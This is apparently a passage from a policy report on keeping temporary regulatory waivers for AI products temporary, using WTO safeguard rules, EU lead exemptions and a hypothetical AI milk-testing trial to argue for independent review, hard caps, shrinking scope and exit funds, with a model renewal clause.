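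The original duties in Colorado's law never applied to anyone, so legislators could not learn from experience whether the law was too strict. They heard predictions from the companies that would have had to comply and from the people the law was meant to protect. Delay also favoured the companies, which had spent little on compliance so far and had little to lose from another postponement. A company that had already built the required systems might have wanted its competitors to do the same.

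### Too few decisions to calculate a rate

Of the Utah agreements, only ElizaChat's, Doctronic's and perhaps Dentacor's have had time to reach the end of a first term. Even if the state had extended all three, that would be too few to show how often it extends waivers. An office that extended only 37 per cent of its waivers in the long run would still extend three in a row about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

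The first extension is the easiest to justify, because a new service needs time to find users. A later decision will be more revealing, once a company has had two years, the state has independent results, and patients rely on the service. Doctronic would reach that point in October 2027 and could not reach Utah's 36-month limit before October 2028.

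## What renewal rules would keep an AI safety waiver temporary?

International trade law already has strict renewal rules for one kind of temporary exemption. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep their tariffs below agreed levels, but a country may break that promise for a while if a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, this relief lasts at most four years at first. The country can extend it only after a new investigation finds that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting to competition. It has to loosen the barrier at regular intervals, and the total can't exceed eight years. It must then wait at least as long as the relief lasted, and never less than two years, before protecting the same product again. (Developing countries get up to two more years, and very short measures have looser rules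 on repetition.)

An AI safety waiver could use most of these terms on a much shorter timetable. Each would prevent a failure seen in other exemptions but also has a drawback.

### Ending unless someone decides otherwise

A waiver should end on its expiry date unless an official has signed a renewal. Under that rule, someone would have had to decide about the Covid test authorizations years earlier. The SANDBOX Act would do nearly the opposite by requiring the White House science office to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed. Molloy and colleagues describe an Australian law under which all legislative instruments expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date. A review found that the system worked well overall. With expiry as the default, though, a useful waiver can end because an office is short of staff.

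Expiry by default achieves little if officials approve every renewal, so the holder should also have to prove that it still needs the waiver and that its product is safe. American courts are unlikely to impose that burden. Coglianese et al. (2021) argue in *Unrules* that the law constrains agencies much less when they lift duties than when they impose them. One of their examples is a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene, which causes cancer. The Court required the workplace safety agency to show a significant risk before tightening its exposure limit, but did nothing about the agency's decision to leave 800,000 petrol station workers out of the new limit. Part of the problem is that nobody in the case had challenged that decision. A company can sue over a new duty, but people put at risk by a waiver may have no right to sue, or may not be organised enough to try. Legislators therefore need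 to write the burden of proof into the waiver law.

Proof of need should include evidence that the holder is preparing to manage without the waiver. The EU restricts lead in electrical equipment but exempts some metal alloys. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025) noted that industry had made barely any progress since 2015 in replacing the lead in machined steel. The European Commission renewed the exemption anyway, for a short term, partly to give companies time to produce better evidence. It also thought ending the exemption would do more harm than good, and it may have been right. But under the WTO's test, ten years without much adjustment would have been a reason to refuse.

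Safety is harder to prove than need, because serious harm may be rare. If a product causes no harm in *n* independent uses, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. So 600 harmless uses rule out only rates above about 1 in 200, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless uses. A small company may never have that many, so a strict burden of proof favours large ones. The agency can reduce this advantage by asking for less evidence when a mistake would do little damage.

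### Deciding separately and on time

An official who approved a waiver has a reason to defend it, so somebody else should decide whether to renew it. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, law professor Sofia Ranchordás (2021) cites advice from the French Council of State, which reviews draft laws, that an inspectorate, an independent council of scientists and administrators, or another expert body should judge legal experiments. Molloy and colleagues would have an independent reviewer report to the legislature.

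A second decision-maker doesn't guarantee a stricter decision. Two agencies review each American anti-dumping duty, yet the United States ended duties at less than half Canada's rate in cases begun between 1998 and 2004. *Shell Games and Fortune Tellers*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade, reports that Canada ended 40 of 85 duties at review in those cases and the EU ended 36 of 82. These figures don't explain the difference, but they show that reviewers' instructions may matter as much as their independence. For an AI waiver, the reviewer should have to decide whether the product met targets that everyone agreed on beforehand. Reviewers with enough technical knowledge are expensive, so a small state might need to share them with others.

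A strict reviewer makes no difference while a waiver stays in force pending a decision. In the EU lead case, companies applied around January 2020 to renew exemptions that were due to end in mid-2021. The Commission did not adopt its decision until September 2025, so the exemptions stayed valid for about four years past that date. Even a refusal would not have ended them immediately, because EU law adds a transition of 12 to 18 months, according to *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024) by ZVEI, which represents German electrical manufacturers. ZVEI also quotes the Commission's advice that companies normally did not need to reapply for exemptions that were past their end dates but still under review.

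An AI waiver should have no holdover, or a single short one for a company that applied on time. Any extra days should count towards the maximum, as the WTO counts provisional protection towards its eight-year limit. A strict expiry date is unfair to a company that does everything right and still has to stop because an official is late. A short holdover reduces that unfairness, and an early deadline for the official's decision makes it less likely.

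### A cap that a new name can't avoid

A hard cap on time under a waiver should apply to the waived rule and the product's use, regardless of the company's or model's name. Time that a subsidiary, a previous owner or an earlier version spent under the waiver should count toward the cap. This would avoid the SANDBOX Act's loophole for new applications and subsidiaries. A waiting period like the WTO's would stop the holder from starting a new waiver the day after the old one ends.

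A cap ends good trials along with bad ones, and lawyers will argue about which products count as successors. Ranchordás thinks the right length depends on the sector and the complexity of the experiment, so no single cap suits every product. But a cap also protects competitors. France's financial regulator has criticised sandboxes because firms inside them face lighter rules than others offering comparable services.

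The waiver should also get smaller at each renewal, as the limits on methyl bromide did, so that fewer people have to move back to the ordinary rule at the end. The European Commission partly did this with lead. It lowered the limit in cast aluminium from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent because scrap metal contained less lead than before, and decided to phase out most uses in machined aluminium, for which manufacturers had reliable substitutes.

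However, a safety trial may need more users over time, because rare harms show up only when many people use the service. A reasonable compromise is to let the trial grow during the first term to the size needed to gather evidence, then shrink it at each renewal. The reviewer can also remove uses whose results are already clear. Some users will still lose a service that works, and the company will struggle to make money from a shrinking market.

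### Agreeing the evidence and the exit at the start

Ranchordás argues that the government should settle an experiment's aims, length, evaluator and data before it starts. Dutch governments have made some legal experiments permanent even though the results were clearly negative. In 2012 the Netherlands also let dentists set their own prices as an experiment, but ended it under political pressure, too early to tell whether it was working. The experiment covered the whole country, so it also had no comparison group.

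If more customers volunteered for an AI waiver trial than it needed, the agency could choose participants by lot and use the rest as a comparison group, collecting the same data from them while they stayed under the ordinary rule. *Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024) proposes trials that companies can join only if they agree to share data. The EU's AI sandboxes will produce some public information because national authorities have to report each year on incidents and lessons learned, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, Coglianese et al. found that few federal agencies have to publish their waivers in the government's official journal.

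Collecting all this data costs money and can intrude on users' privacy. A fixed list of measurements can also miss harms nobody expected, so the agency needs the power to suspend the waiver for any serious harm, even one the list doesn't cover.

Ending a waiver takes money as well as time. The EU gives companies 12 to 18 months to adapt, but the exemption continues throughout, and nobody has to set money aside for the change. Mining regulators often require a company to post a bond to pay for restoring the land. An AI company could similarly deposit enough to pay for moving its customers back to the ordinary rule and keeping them there for six months. A deposit is harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company, which is a good reason to begin with few customers.

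Finally, the agency should use its ordinary process to decide whether to change the rule for everyone. ACUS points out that this gives the public a chance to comment. The trial would be one source of evidence among several. The waiver should end on time even if the new rule isn't ready. Otherwise, a slow agency would create another holdover. Customers may then have to stop using a product that the agency is about to approve.

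### Comparing a strict reviewer with a cap

Suppose a waiver lasts two years and its holder can renew it four times, as under the SANDBOX Act. If each renewal is 90 per cent likely, 66 per cent of waivers last the full ten years, compared with 6 per cent if each renewal is 50 per cent likely. These rates are assumptions chosen to contrast a lenient reviewer with a strict one, not estimates for real AI waivers.

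A three-year cap would limit the renewal at the end of year two to one more year. No waiver could reach year ten unless legislators raised the cap. If *q* is the chance that they raise it to ten years in time, and *r* is the chance of each renewal, the share of waivers reaching year ten is *q* × *r*⁴. The values of *q* in the table are also assumptions.

| Cap | Lenient reviewer (90%): share reaching year ten | Average length | Strict reviewer (50%): share reaching year ten | Average length |
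|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 66% | 8.2 years | 6% | 3.9 years |
| Three years, 50% chance of a rise to ten | 33% | 5.5 years | 3% | 3.2 years |
| Three years, 20% chance of a rise to ten | 13% | 4.0 years | 1% | 2.8 years |
| Three years, never raised | 0% | 2.9 years | 0% | 2.5 years |

With a lenient reviewer and a three-year cap that legislators have a one-in-five chance of raising, 13 per cent of waivers reach year ten. That is twice the share under a strict reviewer with no cap. To match the strict reviewer's share, legislators would have to leave the cap in place more than nine times out of ten. But waivers last almost the same time on average under both designs, about four years. Even if legislators occasionally raise it, a cap greatly reduces the time the public is exposed to a risk.

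When a cap fails, it fails for every holder at once, so the 13 per cent means a one-in-five chance that about 66 of 100 waivers reach year ten and a four-in-five chance that none do. Legislators may also raise a cap gradually, as Utah did from 24 months to 36. Going from three years to ten in one-year steps takes seven votes. If each had an 80 per cent chance of passing, all seven would pass about 21 per cent of the time, so a series of small increases can be as likely as one large increase that looks improbable.

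### A model renewal clause

A legislature could put these rules into a clause like this:

1. This waiver ends twelve months after it begins unless the reviewer signs a renewal for up to twelve more months. Silence is a refusal.
2. The holder must prove that it still needs the waiver, has met the safety targets for the current term and is following its exit plan. Everyone must agree the targets and the data before the waiver begins.
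3. The reviewer must be independent of the holder and of the office that granted the waiver, and must publish reasons for each decision.
4. The holder must apply four months before the end date, and the reviewer must decide one month before it. If the reviewer is late, the waiver may continue once, for up to 30 days.
5. The total may not exceed 36 months, including any delay. Time under an affiliate, a previous owner or an earlier version counts. None of them may then seek release from the same rule for the same use for three years.
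6. Each renewal must cover fewer users or fewer uses than the term before.
7. After a material change to the AI model, people must check every decision in advance until the new version passes the agreed tests. The change does not restart the 36 months.
8. Before starting, the holder must deposit enough money to return every customer to the ordinary rule for six months.
9. The holder may not publish the model or do anything else under the waiver that its end could not undo.
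10. The agency may suspend the waiver at any time to prevent serious harm.
11. By month 18, the agency must announce whether it will propose changing the rule for everyone. A pending proposal does not extend the waiver.

### One waiver from grant to exit

Imagine that a company called Clearvat sells an AI model that reads milk sensors and decides whether each batch can leave the dairy. The law still requires a licensed inspector, who costs a dairy £100,000 a year. Forty dairies volunteer for a trial, and the food agency picks 20 at random to use the model without an inspector. Of these, 18 bottle cow's milk and two goat's milk. The other 20 keep their inspectors and supply the same data. Each dairy produces 125 batches a month. Clearvat pays a government laboratory to test a sample from every batch, and deposits £1 million to cover the cost of ending the trial.

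The agreement's final target is fewer than one missed contamination in 10,000 batches. The first-term target is no misses in at least 5,000 batches of each kind of milk that Clearvat wants to keep testing.

The waiver begins on 1 January. On 1 May Clearvat installs a new model, and inspectors return to approve every batch for four weeks, until the model passes its tests. The new model's decisions during those weeks still count as evidence, but the old model's results no longer do.

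By 1 September, the new version has checked 9,000 batches of cow's milk and missed no contaminated ones, but it has missed two in 1,000 batches of goat's milk. The cow's milk record rules out only miss rates above 1 in 3,000, so it meets the first target but not the final one. The reviewer renews the waiver for cow's milk alone and cuts the number of dairies to 15. The two goat's milk dairies and three others bring back their inspectors, and the exit fund pays for the first six months.

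The following spring, Clearvat has a better model ready but keeps the old one, because switching would restart the count. By September of the second year, the old model has checked 33,000 batches of cow's milk without a miss, which rules out miss rates above about 1 in 11,000. The agency has already announced that it will propose a general rule for AI testing. The reviewer allows ten dairies a final year to try the newer model, since the general rule must work for more than one version.

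The inspectors object to the proposed rule, and the agency takes longer than planned to answer them. The waiver reaches its 36-month cap on 31 December, but the new rule doesn't take effect until 1 May. Ten dairies therefore have to use inspectors for four months, which costs the exit fund about £333,000. After that, any dairy can use any AI system that meets the standard for cow's milk, including systems from Clearvat's competitors.

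Those last inspections were probably unnecessary, and they are a fair example of the drawback of strict expiry. But nobody knew in December that the rule would take only four more months, and the decision on lead came more than four years after the exemptions were due to end. Strict expiry also meant that if the cow's milk results had been bad, the waiver would have ended without anyone having to win a vote against Clearvat.

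### When the product is an AI model

A company may replace an AI model several times during a waiver, and a safe record for one version may not apply to the next. The model clause therefore requires new tests, but this also gives a company like Clearvat a reason to keep an older model when a newer one might be safer. The agency can weaken that incentive by letting the new version run alongside the old one, with only the old one making decisions, while Clearvat collects evidence on both.

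A material change is also hard to define. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) separates clauses that take effect on a fixed date from those that depend on a condition, which give less legal certainty. A waiver that ended whenever the model changed materially would leave the company unsure from week to week whether it was breaking the law. The model clause therefore ends the waiver on a fixed date, and a material change only brings back human checks. A mistake about what counts as material then affects a few weeks of checking.

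All of Clearvat's dairies use the same model, so a single flaw could let contaminated milk through at all of them on the same day. Human inspectors are less likely to fail together. *Experimental Regulations for AI* (Ranchordás, 2021) makes a similar point about discrimination, which an automated system can spread much faster than individual officials could. The 3/*n* calculation is too optimistic here because it assumes that failures are independent. Thirty thousand ordinary batches reveal little about a kind of contamination that has not yet appeared. The risk of simultaneous failure is another reason to limit how many users one waiver covers, even when the results look good.

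Some users will come to depend on the service. A dairy can rehire an inspector, but a patient who relies on an AI system for prescriptions may have no doctor nearby, and someone who confides in a mental health app may be upset when it closes. The company should tell users the end date when they join, stop accepting new users in the last six months, and transfer all users' records to another provider. These steps make the ending easier, but some patients would still have no doctor. Where the ordinary service is that scarce, the agency should plan a replacement before it grants the waiver.

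Expiry may achieve almost nothing once a company has published its model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, because anyone can keep a copy and no government can recall them all. The effect depends on whom the waived rule binds. If Clearvat published its weights, a dairy could still run the model after the waiver ended, but it would need an inspector again because the milk rule binds dairies. If the waiver had instead excused a developer from testing a dangerous model before publishing it, restoring the rule after publication could not undo the release. Legislators should treat permission to publish as a permanent exemption and decide on it through the ordinary process.

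### Will anyone invest in a product that may have to stop?

A firm end date will discourage some companies. Kysar counts disruption to planning among the main drawbacks of temporary laws. Few firms have joined American sandboxes, and Brennen and Perault report that Nevada's business department attributed this partly to applicants' doubts about whether taking part was worthwhile. Strict terms could reduce participation further.

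But short trials don't necessarily drive investors away. Brennen and Perault cite a study of Britain's financial sandbox, where tests are short. Joining the sandbox increased the capital that firms raised over the next two years by about 15 per cent, and made them 50 per cent more likely to raise any. This shows that investors liked the firms, but doesn't show whether the public benefited. It also has limited relevance to a waiver that expires with nothing to replace it, because successful British firms could get a full licence. Investors probably care more about what happens after the trial than about how long it lasts.

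Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and may give people more certainty in the long run. That seems right if the trial leads to a clear permanent rule. A company that needs seven years to recover its investment should ask for a permanent rule directly, since a three-year waiver would be too short.

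A stronger objection is that a strict ending could remove a useful service. If inspectors were so scarce that dairies had to pour milk away, ending the waiver could do more harm than another year of AI testing. The exit fund can pay inspectors, but that doesn't help if there are too few to hire. An agency that foresees this problem can set a longer cap at the start, while nobody yet depends on the service. If it discovers the problem in the last month, it should have to ask the legislature for more time. Asking is slow and awkward, and legislators may refuse for bad reasons, but the alternative is to let the agency extend any waiver it finds inconvenient to end.

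### Can a cap bind later legislators?

A later legislature can raise the cap or repeal the whole clause, much as Congress waives its own budget rules. Kysar also expects that blocking one route will shift political pressure to another. In trade law, for example, an industry that reaches the eight-year limit on safeguards can seek anti-dumping duties, which have reviews but no maximum length.

Legislators can still make the cap harder to raise. They can put it in a statute, so an agency can't change it alone, and require the reviewer's report to be public before any vote to raise the cap. They can also limit any higher cap to new waivers, which would remove current holders' main reason to lobby for one. A later legislature could drop these protections too, but it would have to do so openly.

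Other countries help enforce the WTO's rules. Once a country has protected an industry for three years, the exporting countries it harms can generally retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits of similar value, which makes the exemption more expensive to keep. A fee that rises at each renewal could have a similar effect on an AI waiver. If the waiver saves a dairy £100,000 a year, the fee might be nothing in the first year, £50,000 in the second and £100,000 in the third. The fee would then equal the saving, so the dairy would have little reason to ask legislators for a fourth year. The money should go to the general treasury, because an agency that kept it would have its own reason to renew.
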